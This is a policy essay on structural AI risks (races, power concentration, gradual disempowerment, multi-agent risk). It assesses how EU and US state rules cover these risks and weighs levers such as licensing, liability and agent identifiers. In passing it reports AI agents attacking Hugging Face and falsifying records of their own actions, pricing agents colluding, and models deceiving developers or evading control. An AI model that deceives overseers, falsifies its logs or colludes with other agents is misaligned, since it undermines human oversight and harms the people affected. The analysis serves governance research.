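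The post argues that much of the work can wait, because people can study a gradual problem as it appears and will have better AI to help them by then. Kulveit and colleagues answer that disempowerment may damage the means people would use to correct it. In the revenue example, voters who want to restrict AI are in a strong position while wages supply 69% of revenue. Once wages supply 35%, about 28% of revenue comes from taxes on income from AI, and a government that restricts AI puts that part of its budget at risk.

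Neither side has shown that there is a point of no return, or where it would lie. In "Gradual Disempowerment", Kulveit and colleagues list this as an open research question, and 80,000 Hours says the likelihood of these scenarios is very uncertain. The paper makes a good case that AI could weaken people's influence, but its case that the loss would be irreversible is much less complete.

### Which indicators would give enough warning

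Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators for each of the three systems, but they do not say which values should cause alarm. The table suggests some readings:

| Indicator | Evidence for the thesis | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Labour's and AI's shares of national income | Labour's share falls for years in many countries while AI's share rises | Wages keep up with growth even where firms use AI heavily |
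| Major business decisions and spending that AI controls | The amount rises, and firms that require human approval lose market share | Firms that require human approval do just as well |
| Share of popular content that AI mainly creates | The share rises, and people find it harder to avoid content they say they don't want | The share rises, but people can still choose what they see |
| AI's role in lawmaking, courts and policing | Its role grows while elections and public objections change fewer decisions | Its role grows, but voters and courts still change policy as often |

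"Gradual Disempowerment" also suggests tracking AI's role in lobbying and financial regulation, where economic power turns into political power. If automated firms won looser rules and then automated faster, that would be evidence of the feedback the paper describes.

Wages may give a false sense of safety. In a simple model that Kulveit and colleagues adapt from the economists Korinek and Suh, wages rise early in automation and then collapse before AI can do every task. When AI does most of a job cheaply, demand can grow for the part that only people can do, until AI can do that part too. The low unemployment that Kapoor and Narayanan cite is good evidence against mass displacement so far, but in this model employment could look healthy until shortly before the collapse.

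Hiring could give an earlier signal, because a firm can stop taking on trainees without dismissing anyone. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills that AI may soon replace. Economists could compare young workers in the jobs most exposed to AI with young workers elsewhere and with older workers in the same jobs. A gap might still come from high interest rates or a slump in one industry, so they would also need to compare similar firms that use AI to different degrees. Even a clear result would support only the first part of the argument, that AI is replacing workers, and not the claim that governments have stopped listening to them.

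The speed of change also affects how useful a warning is. Suppose labour's share of income normally varies by about one point a year. A steady fall of half a point a year might take four years to stand out, but would leave decades to respond. A fall of five points a year would be obvious almost at once, but it would halve labour's share in six years. The hardest case is a long stable period followed by a steep fall, as in the wage model.

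It also matters whether people can take back work they have given to AI. Sienicki and Sienicki hold that disempowerment is permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way to restore it. None of the indicators in the table directly measures whether people could realistically restore their influence.

A government could measure part of gradual disempowerment with drills. Once a year, a tax office could work for a week without AI and report how many returns its staff processed. If they handled 80% of the normal load one year and 20% five years later, the office would have lost much of its ability to go back to working without AI, even if its everyday service had improved. Officials would learn this before any crisis, without having to agree on a single measure of human influence.

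Courts that use AI recommendations could publish how often judges reject them. A falling rate might mean that the AI has improved or that judges have stopped checking, so an independent office could put deliberately wrong recommendations into test cases and count how many the judges catch.

The thesis would be much better supported if such results worsened in many countries at once, even after voters had elected governments that promised to reverse the trend. A country that used AI heavily but could still run its services without it, and changed course when voters asked, would be good evidence that heavy use need not make the loss irreversible.

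## What testing-based rules cover today

Whether current rules cover any of the four risks depends largely on how they define harm. Developers must assess and report the dangers that fall within the definition, but can leave out the rest. The EU defines harm broadly but gives developers a lot of discretion. The American state laws define it so narrowly that they exclude most structural risks.

### The EU's definition and its two lists

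The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Article 3*, which is part of the act, defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because of harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread widely through the companies and customers that depend on the models. Capabilities are high-impact if they match or exceed those of the most advanced models.

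Harm to society as a whole could include all four risks, but the definition covers only risks specific to high-impact capabilities. A strict reading would exclude any risk that much simpler software also poses. The German petrol-pricing algorithms of 2017 would then be a reason to exclude algorithmic collusion. On a looser reading, the definition also covers risks that the best models make much worse. Race dynamics fit neither reading well, because the pressure on a developer comes from its rivals rather than from its own model's capabilities.

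Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that developers can follow to show that they comply with the act. Under the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
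- manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Of the four risks, manipulation is the closest to power concentration, since someone could use it to win or keep office. But none of the four is about who controls a model or how many people depend on it.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks. It first lists risks that could come from its model, drawing on examples that include risks to economic security and democratic processes, and "risks from concentration of power". It must consider past incidents, information about similar models, and any relevant information from the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk and decides which ones are systemic.

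Several of the sources the Code lists concern multi-agent risk, including a tendency to collude with other AI systems, poor coordination or conflict with them, and the number of people and businesses that use the model. Signatories also consider whether a risk grows with a model's reach, sets off chain reactions or would be hard to reverse. These features describe monoculture and gradual disempowerment rather well, but the Code still requires a link to high-impact capabilities.

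The AI Office could therefore make a signatory consider multi-agent risk, but could less easily make the signatory assess it fully. If the AI Office told signatories that shopping agents built on different models were raising prices together, each signatory would have to take this into account. A signatory that then classed the risk as systemic would have to gather market information, test its model, work out how the harm could arise, estimate the risk and keep monitoring after release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a developer repeats the process until every risk it has identified is acceptable.

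But a developer could answer that simple programs already raise prices, so the risk is not specific to advanced models. The AI Office would then have to argue that the developer had misread the definition. The Code offers some support, since signatories agree to interpret the text in light of its purpose and, when in doubt, to read in good faith the rules on identifying risks.

Power concentration might satisfy the definition more easily, since only a very capable model could replace most of a government's officials. But it would be difficult to assess, because a developer would have to judge whether its customer, or the developer itself, was becoming too powerful. The developer could then mostly just add safeguards to the model or protect it better from theft. It can't make a government keep its staff, and it has little reason to help a competitor catch up.

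The Code's rules for comparing models could also miss gradual disempowerment. A developer can get lighter duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already gone through the process. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. This avoids repeating work needlessly when the danger lies in the model. But if 50 equally capable models each replace a few more workers, all of them could pass the comparison while the total effect grows.

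The act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves another gap, because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are put on the market. The Code asks signatories to manage risks during development, but a company that keeps its strongest model for its own research, with no plan to sell it, might argue that the act doesn't apply. Exclusive access to such a model is one of the main routes to power concentration.

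The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that have not signed must still obey the AI Act and show in some other way that they do.

### More than 50 people in a single incident

California's SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish and follow a framework for managing "catastrophic risk". In AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the law, the definition has three main conditions:

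1. The developer's work on the model, or its use or release of it, could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss.
2. The harm would arise from "a single incident".
3. In that incident, the model would do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack, or an act equivalent to murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

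The second condition excludes most slow or scattered harm. If pricing agents added five cents a litre to 25 billion litres of petrol, drivers would lose $1.25 billion. That is above the threshold, but it would not count because the loss would be spread over hundreds of millions of separate sales. A steady loss of jobs or of voters' influence would not count either, however large it became.

The third condition excludes some sudden disasters. In the earlier example of a thousand hospitals using the same model, an unusual date format could disrupt them all on one morning, and more than 50 patients might die. That is arguably a single incident, but it wouldn't count because a scheduling mistake is not a weapon, an attack, a crime or an escape from control.

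An AI-assisted coup could fall outside the definition because people would direct it. If a president orders AI systems to seize a court building, the systems are acting under human oversight. The law also excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so it would not cover a model that obeys a president who makes only lawful requests.

SB 53 does better on some multi-agent risks. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, they engaged in the kind of conduct on the law's list, and a similar attack that caused more than $1 billion in damage would probably meet all three conditions. Large developers therefore have a legal reason to consider what groups of their own agents might do. But the law does not require them to test agents in groups, and it leaves them to describe their own methods and thresholds.

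SB 53 does not count a fall in share value as property damage, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also has a section on loss of equity. A market crash set off by trading agents might therefore not count under either law, even if it happened within minutes.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, a comparison by the law firm Morrison Foerster, finds that the two states define catastrophic risk the same way and require identical frameworks and transparency reports. New York's law therefore adds a second enforcer, but its definition excludes the same risks.

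### Duties that do not wait for a test result

Both state laws also impose some duties regardless of a developer's test results. In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. New York allows 72 hours, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers in both states have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) adds that New York's financial regulator can pass incident reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general.

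In California, a critical safety incident can occur without anyone being injured. The term covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. Some of the agents involved in the Hugging Face attack falsified records of their own actions during a test designed to measure hacking skills, not to provoke deception, so a developer might have to report a similar case today. Such reports can alert a government to group behaviour that no evaluator thought to test.

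The EU's threshold for harm is lower. Under the AI Act, a "serious incident" can be a single death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. The hospital failure would count if a patient died, even though no model had attacked anything or escaped. But the Act requires a report only when there is an incident or malfunction, so nobody would have to report 50 tax offices slowly losing the ability to work without AI.

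Developers' internal use of their models matters for both races and power. Large developers must send California a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this use, normally every three months, and IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* describes a similar duty in New York. These summaries might show that a company relies heavily on a dangerous model before release, but they don't have to show how far the model is ahead of models available to outsiders, or how many people can change its instructions. California also exempts the summaries from its public records law, so rival companies and journalists could not use them to track the gap.

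An employee may know who can change a model's training, even when a test can't show it. Goemans and colleagues cite whistleblower protection, including that in California's SB 53, as an example of governance that does not work through the model. The state can pass employees' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. But SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk, so an engineer who found that an executive had planted a hidden loyalty in a model might need to connect it to a weapon, an attack or an escape, or to a breach of the law's other duties.

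New York's final law has no whistleblower protections and does not require outside audits, according to MultiState. SB 53 does not require outside audits either. It does require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risk, and to state in each transparency report how far those third parties were involved. A company could apparently comply by saying that none were.

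SB 53 partly addresses race dynamics, though it doesn't mention them. A large developer has to follow its own framework and publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days of any material change. A company can still weaken its safeguards openly because a rival is close behind, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge to pause, but it can't lawfully do so in secret. SB 53 also holds each firm to standards that the firm largely sets for itself, unlike the shared test in the earlier two-firm example.

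### Company frameworks and public institutes

Developers had safety frameworks before these laws, and most are about assessing a model's capabilities before release. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework covers weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. Anthropic's policy has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for automated AI research.

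None of these categories covers groups of agents or insiders who misuse their power. Automated AI research comes closest to covering insider misuse, because a company whose models do much of its research could extend its lead. But the threshold measures whether a model can do the research, and a company with strong security and a loyal model could satisfy every safeguard while gaining that lead. The accord that leading companies signed at the White House in September 2026 does not cover these risks either, because it is voluntary and unenforceable.

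The UK's AI Security Institute, which tested Mythos, also studies societal resilience. In December 2025 it published a survey of about 2,000 British adults, which found that about a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year. No test of a model would have produced that figure, and repeating the survey would show whether people were becoming more dependent. But emotional reliance is only a small part of gradual disempowerment, and a similar survey of courts or tax offices would be closer to what Kulveit and colleagues worry about. The institute also has no power to make companies change anything.

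### What the largest companies acknowledge

The laws for advanced models do not apply to most companies that use AI, although these companies decide how many workers to replace and how many agents to deploy. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) examined whether such companies publicly acknowledge the risks. They studied the 100 largest listed companies in the world and a random sample of 100 from the next 900. From almost 14,000 search results, they selected 539 documents, including an annual report from every company. They used a language model to find statements that recognised any of 24 AI risks, and people checked each classification.

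The figures for the 100 largest companies were very low for all four structural risks:

| Risk in the study | Companies that acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 0% |
| Power centralisation | 0% |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% |
| Loss of human agency | 4% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 35% |
| Discrimination | 41% |

The experts in the team's earlier survey ranked competitive dynamics and power centralisation among the five most severe risks. They also ranked multi-agent risks first among the risks that companies using AI in their work or products should address. Only one of the 96 such companies among the largest 100 mentioned multi-agent risks.

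These results show that companies rarely discuss structural risks, but they don't show that model testing is the reason. Only 4% acknowledged dangerous capabilities, even though model tests look for them, and about a third acknowledged no AI risk at all. Saeri and colleagues point to a simpler explanation, that companies tend to report risks to their own finances and neglect risks that fall on other people. Discrimination can lead to a lawsuit and a cyberattack can shut a company down, but a dominant company has no similar reason to describe its dominance as a danger.

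The study measured what companies say in public, and a company might manage a risk without mentioning it. It also covered only companies listed on a stock market in December 2025, which excluded OpenAI and Anthropic. It is therefore better evidence about large firms that use AI than about the leading AI developers. However, the 13 companies among the largest 100 that develop general-purpose models were also selective. Eleven acknowledged discrimination and only two acknowledged misalignment.

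### How far the charge of neglect holds

In the table, "partly covered" means that some duty applies to part of the risk.

| Rules | Race dynamics | Power concentration | Gradual disempowerment | Multi-agent risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Partly covered: all signatories must assess the same four risks before release | Partly covered: signatories must consider it, but can decide that it is not systemic | Partly covered: signatories must consider economic security and democratic processes | Partly covered: the Code lists collusion and conflict between AI systems as sources of risk |
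| California's SB 53 | Partly covered: large developers must publish and justify changes to their frameworks | Absent | Absent | Partly covered: sudden attacks or escapes by a developer's agents |
| New York's RAISE Act | Partly covered, as in California | Absent | Absent | Partly covered, as in California |
| Company frameworks | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent as a category of its own |

No rule fully covers any of the four risks, so the critics are largely right about the gaps. A claim that regulators have overlooked these risks altogether would be weaker, because the EU's experts named power concentration and collusion between AI systems in the Code. That criticism is fairest when applied to the American state laws, which leave out power concentration and gradual disempowerment, and to the companies' own frameworks.

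Multi-agent risk is the most likely of the four to get better coverage under existing rules, because the AI Office can already ask about it and evaluators have begun to test for it. Rules for agents are still limited elsewhere. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) compares the official policies of seven countries and the EU, and notes that existing policies often do not directly address who authorises an agent, who monitors it and who can step in. Singapore issued a framework for AI agents in January 2026 but relies mainly on non-binding guidance.

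Testing is only part of the reason for these gaps. Many of the duties in the state laws do not depend on a test result, but they still do not cover slow and scattered harm because the definition of catastrophic risk excludes it. Even if California replaced every evaluation with an outside audit, the auditors would have no reason to look at the overcharged drivers. A broader definition would cover such harms, but developers could not assess most of them by testing their models. Legislators would therefore also have to decide who should collect the evidence and who should act on it.

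Older laws also cover some of the risks. Competition authorities can investigate price-fixing, and courts can rule on whether a government has exceeded its powers. Saeri and colleagues note that financial companies in the EU must report major IT incidents, which would include some AI failures. These laws help most when there is a victim, a suspect or a breakdown to investigate. Gradual disempowerment may produce none of these, and none of the rules in the table makes anyone responsible for adding up the effects of many models.

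## Which structural levers reach which risks

A structural lever is a rule that changes incentives, ownership, scale or interaction across many developers and users, regardless of how any one model performs on tests. Governments have seven main kinds, ranging from limits on training to laws that require humans to make certain decisions. None of them addresses all four risks, and several reduce one risk but make another worse.

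### Caps on training compute

A training cap limits the number of operations used to train one model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs above 10^22. These limits are very strict. California's SB 53 applies only above 10^26, and DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open model, already exceeds the proposed cap at about 4 × 10^24.

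A cap on computing power for training slows a race because developers can no longer get ahead by outspending their rivals on training. Authorities could plausibly enforce it, since the largest runs need thousands of specialised chips. But developers would still compete on algorithms. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examines 36 innovations used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. About half could have been developed with only eight H100s, a common high-end AI chip. The estimates leave out failed experiments, so the inventors may have used more computing power than they reported. However, researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully.

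Better algorithms also weaken the cap. The compute needed to reach a given ability has fallen about threefold each year. At that rate, a model trained with 10^24 operations three years from now would match one trained with 2.7 × 10^25 today. A regulator would have to keep lowering the cap or restrict research, as Scher and colleagues propose. It would have to measure what the best models below the cap can do to know when to lower it, so even this lever depends on tests of single models.

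A cap does nothing about models that already exist, so firms can keep replacing workers with them, and agents built on them can keep interacting. The cap's main side effect is to delay useful AI along with dangerous AI.

### Licensing and entity-based regulation

Entity-based regulation attaches duties to a company and its conduct rather than to a particular model. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest that the duties could apply to any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They take no position on how strict the duties should be. A company's obligations could range from disclosing its riskiest activities to needing a licence and facing constant inspection, as nuclear plants do.

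Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer a spending threshold partly because a model's size is a poor guide to its abilities. OpenAI's o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, although it almost certainly used too little training compute to be covered by California's vetoed 2024 bill. They also warn against rules that apply only once a model shows dangerous properties, because such rules would give developers a reason not to look for them.

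This lever addresses races by giving every large developer the same minimum duties. It addresses power concentration because inspectors can ask about things no model test covers, such as who can change a model's training or whether executives have quietly abolished an internal check. It can also catch risks from combinations of models. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer has a powerful agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it, and the danger comes from using them together.

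Entity-based rules leave out the thousands of employers and agencies that use AI, so they barely affect gradual disempowerment. Ball and Ramakrishnan also admit that they don't have a very good answer for dangerous models that spread beyond the largest developers. The main side effect is that a costly licence can keep out new competitors. A high spending threshold would protect small firms, but not a firm that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Regulators would need reliable figures for each company's spending and internal use of AI, and evidence that better procedures reduce incidents.

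### Liability

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it. To award damages, a court needs a defendant, an injury and a causal link between them.

Liability can help prevent some multi-agent accidents. Suppose a supplier's agent sends wrong data to a hospital's scheduling agent, which cancels an urgent operation, and the patient dies. The family can sue, investigators can trace the messages, and the court can divide responsibility between the hospital and the supplier. The prospect of such a lawsuit gives both a reason to check what their agents connect to.

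Suppose 50 employers in a town each use AI to replace a few workers. Wages fall, the town collects less tax, and it closes a school. The pupils' parents are worse off, but each employer acted lawfully, no single model caused the closure, and courts do not normally treat lower tax revenue as an injury to a parent. Making it easier to win damages would not help these parents, because they have nobody to sue.

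Weil (2024) wants liability to be the centrepiece of AI governance, but accepts in *The limits of liability* that it cannot realistically address some structural harms or "highly attenuated causal chains". In his example, a developer publishes details that help slower rivals catch up, and the leading developers respond by moving faster and taking less care. Weil thinks it would be neither feasible nor appropriate to make the developer that published the details pay for the resulting harm. He also considers liability a weak check on governments, which often have legal immunity and whose officials respond more to political incentives than to financial ones.

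Liability also deters too little when a company could cause more damage than it can pay for. If a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million. Weil would therefore add punitive damages in "near misses", smaller accidents that reveal the same danger. If near misses were ten times as likely as the catastrophe, punitive damages of $9 billion for each would add the missing $900 million to the company's expected loss. This works only if the near misses happen before the catastrophe. In a talk at the Berkman Klein Center, Weil also proposed strict liability, under which victims need not prove carelessness, and compulsory insurance, with more coverage required for models with more dangerous capabilities.

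The main side effect of liability is that developers may withhold useful products or move to countries with weaker rules. Courts would also need records of what each agent did, and insurers would need data on how often near misses come before larger accidents.

### Competition law and ownership rules

Competition authorities can block mergers, punish firms that abuse a dominant position, make it easier for customers to switch and sometimes break up a company. Ownership rules can stop one firm from controlling chips, data centres and models at once. These measures address power concentration by increasing the number of owners who can refuse to cooperate or offer an alternative. They can also reduce monoculture if customers spread among the new suppliers.

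Breaking up AI developers would leave them dependent on the same suppliers. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC as having a "near monopoly" in advanced chips, and the Dutch company ASML as having another in the machines that make them. Competition law also does little about a government's own use of AI, and competing companies have as much reason as a monopolist to replace workers with AI.

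*AI and the Economy* (2026) notes, as a reason for caution, that new firms and technologies have usually displaced market leaders eventually. That record is less reassuring if a leader's AI helps it build the next model. Competition law may act too late in that case. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) points out that it works largely after the fact and depends on agencies' staff and money for lawsuits.

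The most serious side effect of antitrust enforcement is that it adds competitors to the race to develop AI. Fear of antitrust cases may also deter developers from cooperating on safety. Authorities would need to measure each firm's share of computing power and how easily its customers could switch to another provider.

### Identifiers and interaction rules for agents

In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) argue that agents need shared systems outside the agents themselves, just as road safety depends on traffic lights and number plates as well as on good drivers. For example, an identifier would distinguish one running agent from another. It could also show which safeguards the agent has and, where necessary, link it to a person or company accountable for it.

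This can reduce multi-agent risk in several ways. Courts can use an agent's identifier to find the defendant. An identifier can also link a group of agents to the agent that created them, which helps when someone splits a harmful task into parts that look innocent. Companies can refuse to deal with agents that lack certain safeguards, much as browsers warn users about insecure websites. Chan and colleagues also suggest separate channels for agents, so that a payment service could block all agents while a harmful message was spreading among them, without blocking people.

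An identifier would not stop two properly registered pricing agents from learning to keep prices high, though it would help an investigator find them. It would also have almost no effect on races or on who owns AI. Chan and colleagues deliberately leave out diffuse effects such as widespread unemployment, but *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests that statistics based on identifiers could show governments how widely agents operate in high-risk settings, which would help measure gradual disempowerment.

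The main side effect is a loss of privacy. A leak could reveal what people do through their agents, and whistleblowers could lose their anonymity. Chan and colleagues therefore suggest having a trusted intermediary hold the identities and release them only when necessary.

Some of the technology already exists. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation released version 1.0 of A2A, a standard that agents use to communicate and coordinate tasks. But *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) argues that current protocols leave a gap in establishing who is legally responsible for what agents do. A useful measure would be how often investigators can trace a harmful action to someone legally responsible.

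### International agreements

An international agreement can extend caps, licences or inspections to foreign rivals. It addresses race dynamics by giving each country evidence that the others are holding back too. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would track AI chips, inspect data centres and restrict some research.

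*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) argues that compliance would be easier to check for new chips than for old ones. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the start. Chips already sold are harder to find, especially if someone has smuggled them or a government keeps them at a military site. Inspectors would need good estimates of the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total, because even a small percentage may be enough for a dangerous training run.

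A model that took 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train may run on only a few, and its parameters are easy to copy. A country that deleted such a model might be unable to prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Barnett therefore wants governments to prepare before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model.

An agreement about training would leave existing models in use and would not stop a government from replacing its own officials with AI. It would affect multi-agent risk only if countries also agreed on rules for agents. Its main side effect would be intrusive inspection, which could expose military or commercial secrets.

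### Measures that preserve human influence

Some measures directly counter gradual disempowerment by keeping people's work and consent important. One is to tax wages and income from capital at the same rate. In the earlier revenue example, the government taxed wages more heavily, which rewarded moving work from people to AI. Equal rates would remove that advantage. The government could also share the revenue among its citizens.

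*When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) finds that this lever can conflict with competition policy. If competition reduces AI companies' profits faster than governments learn to tax their gains, less money is available to share. The paper recommends designing the two policies together.

Another measure is to require that humans make certain decisions, such as whether to imprison someone, use force against protesters or dismiss a senior official. This also addresses power concentration, because a leader would still need the cooperation of people who could refuse. EU data-protection law already gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects.

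A decision reserved for officials can easily become a formality. An official who has to approve 400 AI recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each. To keep real influence, officials need enough time, independent information and protection from dismissal when they disagree. Governments could measure that influence with the drills and planted errors described earlier. The main side effects are slower and more expensive services, and a country that accepts them may worry about falling behind other countries. These measures do little about competition among developers or AI's influence on culture.

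### Slowing a race and dispersing power

Caps and licences can slow a race but may entrench a few firms. A licence costing $50 million a year would take 5% of a $1 billion budget but only 0.5% of a $10 billion budget. A cap can also protect the leaders, because a company that has already trained a model with 10^26 operations could keep using it after a lower cap took effect, while a newcomer could not train one that large.

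Breaking up firms has the opposite effect. Suppose a government splits two equal AI companies into four equal ones. Competition authorities often measure concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares, and that total would fall from 5,000 to 2,500. But in one version of Armstrong and colleagues' race model, with strong enmity between firms that don't know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 0% to 50%. An increase is plausible if each firm chooses its own safety level.

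Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* considers merging all Western efforts to build artificial general intelligence, an extreme way to end a race. Western developers would no longer race each other, but no other Western project could check the merged one, the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI, and the project would be closer to the US government. The effect on competition with China is unclear, since China might speed up in response. Forethought is very unsure overall, but tentatively guesses that merging would be bad because it would concentrate power. *AI centralization and the One Ring* likewise argues that keeping several projects could relieve much of the worry about one dominant project.

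Much of the conflict disappears if one rule, such as the shared audit and fixed waiting period discussed earlier, limits how fast every firm can move. The government can then keep ownership divided among several firms without giving them more reason to rush. But inspectors have more companies to watch, and rivals the rule doesn't cover can still rush.

A policy package could combine four parts:

1. Every developer that spends more than $1 billion a year needs a licence, passes the same audit and observes the same waiting period.
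2. Licensed developers may not merge, and courts, legislatures and independent researchers get access to comparable models and enough computing power to run them.
3. Agents that spend money or run important services carry identifiers, and their owners keep records that a court can use.
4. People make certain decisions in courts, police forces and tax offices, and the government taxes wages and AI profits at the same rate.

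The licence would reduce race dynamics at home, though not between countries. By itself, it would probably increase power concentration, because it adds fixed costs and gives the government more control over developers. The merger ban, shared access and reserved decisions would reduce power concentration. A government that introduced licences first could therefore make power concentration worse until it added the other measures.

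The package would slow gradual disempowerment in public institutions more than in private firms, which could still replace workers with AI. It would reduce multi-agent accidents that investigators can trace. Its effect on monoculture is less certain. The merger ban would preserve some variety, but models might become more alike if every developer trained them to pass the same audit. Auditors would therefore need to check whether models fail on the same inputs, as well as whether each one passes.

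### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that structural rules concentrate power in the state. A government that licenses developers, tracks chips and registers agents can decide who builds the most powerful technology and see much of what people do with it. It could refuse a licence to a company that serves its opponents, or use the registry to find a critic. All these powers would help a leader who wanted to escape other people's control. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the American advocacy group ARI, claims that the Trump administration already regularly blocks releases on unspecified criteria. The claim is hard to verify, but the government's unexplained reversal on Anthropic's Fable 5 shows why people worry.

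Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more dangerous. They argue that if a private company built superintelligence, one to ten people might control it, with little public oversight. They would limit the government's new powers through narrow legal authority, transparency and joint control by several countries. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive and its builders can control it. Someone who doubts either should give more weight to the danger from the state. The objection is also much weaker against liability, because injured people can sue without a minister's permission.

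Structural rules could also suppress AI's benefits. If new AI systems would prevent 100,000 deaths a year, a rule that delayed them by two years would lead to 200,000 deaths, and few of the victims' families would know the rule was responsible. Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would sacrifice some benefits. To reduce the loss, they would let people keep using existing models and develop AI for narrow purposes such as self-driving cars.

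Rules about how people use AI can be especially burdensome. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to a Texas bill under which a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media. That burden is a good reason to reserve only a few important decisions for people. But a short list would not cover most private automation, so a government that avoids the burden cannot expect a large effect on gradual disempowerment.

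Another objection is that national rules stop at the border. Koonin (2026), a physicist at the Hoover Institution, argues that verification problems make AI development fundamentally different from earlier technologies with both civilian and military uses. Liability has a similar weakness, since a foreign developer may have no assets that a court can seize. Weil suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. A government can also require foreign companies that sell in its market to follow its rules, but this will not restrain a foreign army. The objection is much weaker against reserved decisions or rules for agents in domestic services, because one country can adopt those alone.

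Finally, large companies may capture the rules, which is David Sacks's complaint about Amodei's plan. These companies employ many of the experts that a regulator needs and can afford lobbyists. Lawfare reports that officials in the US executive branch were considering a self-regulatory organisation for AI, in which the industry would write and enforce its own binding rules under a government agency's supervision. Companies could appeal to the agency and then to a federal court. Lawfare argues that careful design can prevent both capture and excessive regulation.

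Supervision would help, but a public body should set the maximum pace, because an agreement among competitors would raise antitrust problems. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* notes that thresholds based on training compute automatically exempt smaller developers. This spares small firms the costs of regulation, but it doesn't stop the largest firms from influencing the rules.

### What happened in other industries

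Governments have tried versions of all seven levers outside AI, and the results depended heavily on whether they could measure what they were regulating. In the 1990s the United States capped sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants. Instruments at each large plant measured these emissions continuously, and they fell by more than half. AI chips would need an equally reliable way to show how their owners used them.

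The United States licenses nuclear plants strictly and has a good safety record. Its worst commercial nuclear accident, at Three Mile Island in 1979, released little radiation. But US utilities ordered no new reactors for about three decades after 1978. The worry about lost benefits is therefore reasonable, though high construction costs and weak demand also contributed, and this case doesn't show how much was due to licensing.

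Liability worked for asbestos, but late. Johns-Manville, the largest American producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of lawsuits, decades after doctors had linked asbestos to fatal lung disease. The victims had an identifiable injury and a short list of companies to sue, and people who gradually lose influence would have neither.

In 1984 the US government broke up the telephone company AT&T. Competition in long-distance calls grew and prices fell, though other regulatory changes helped. By the end of 2006, one of the regional companies created by the break-up had bought AT&T and several of the other regional companies, and had taken the AT&T name. Dispersing economic power may therefore require continuing limits on mergers.

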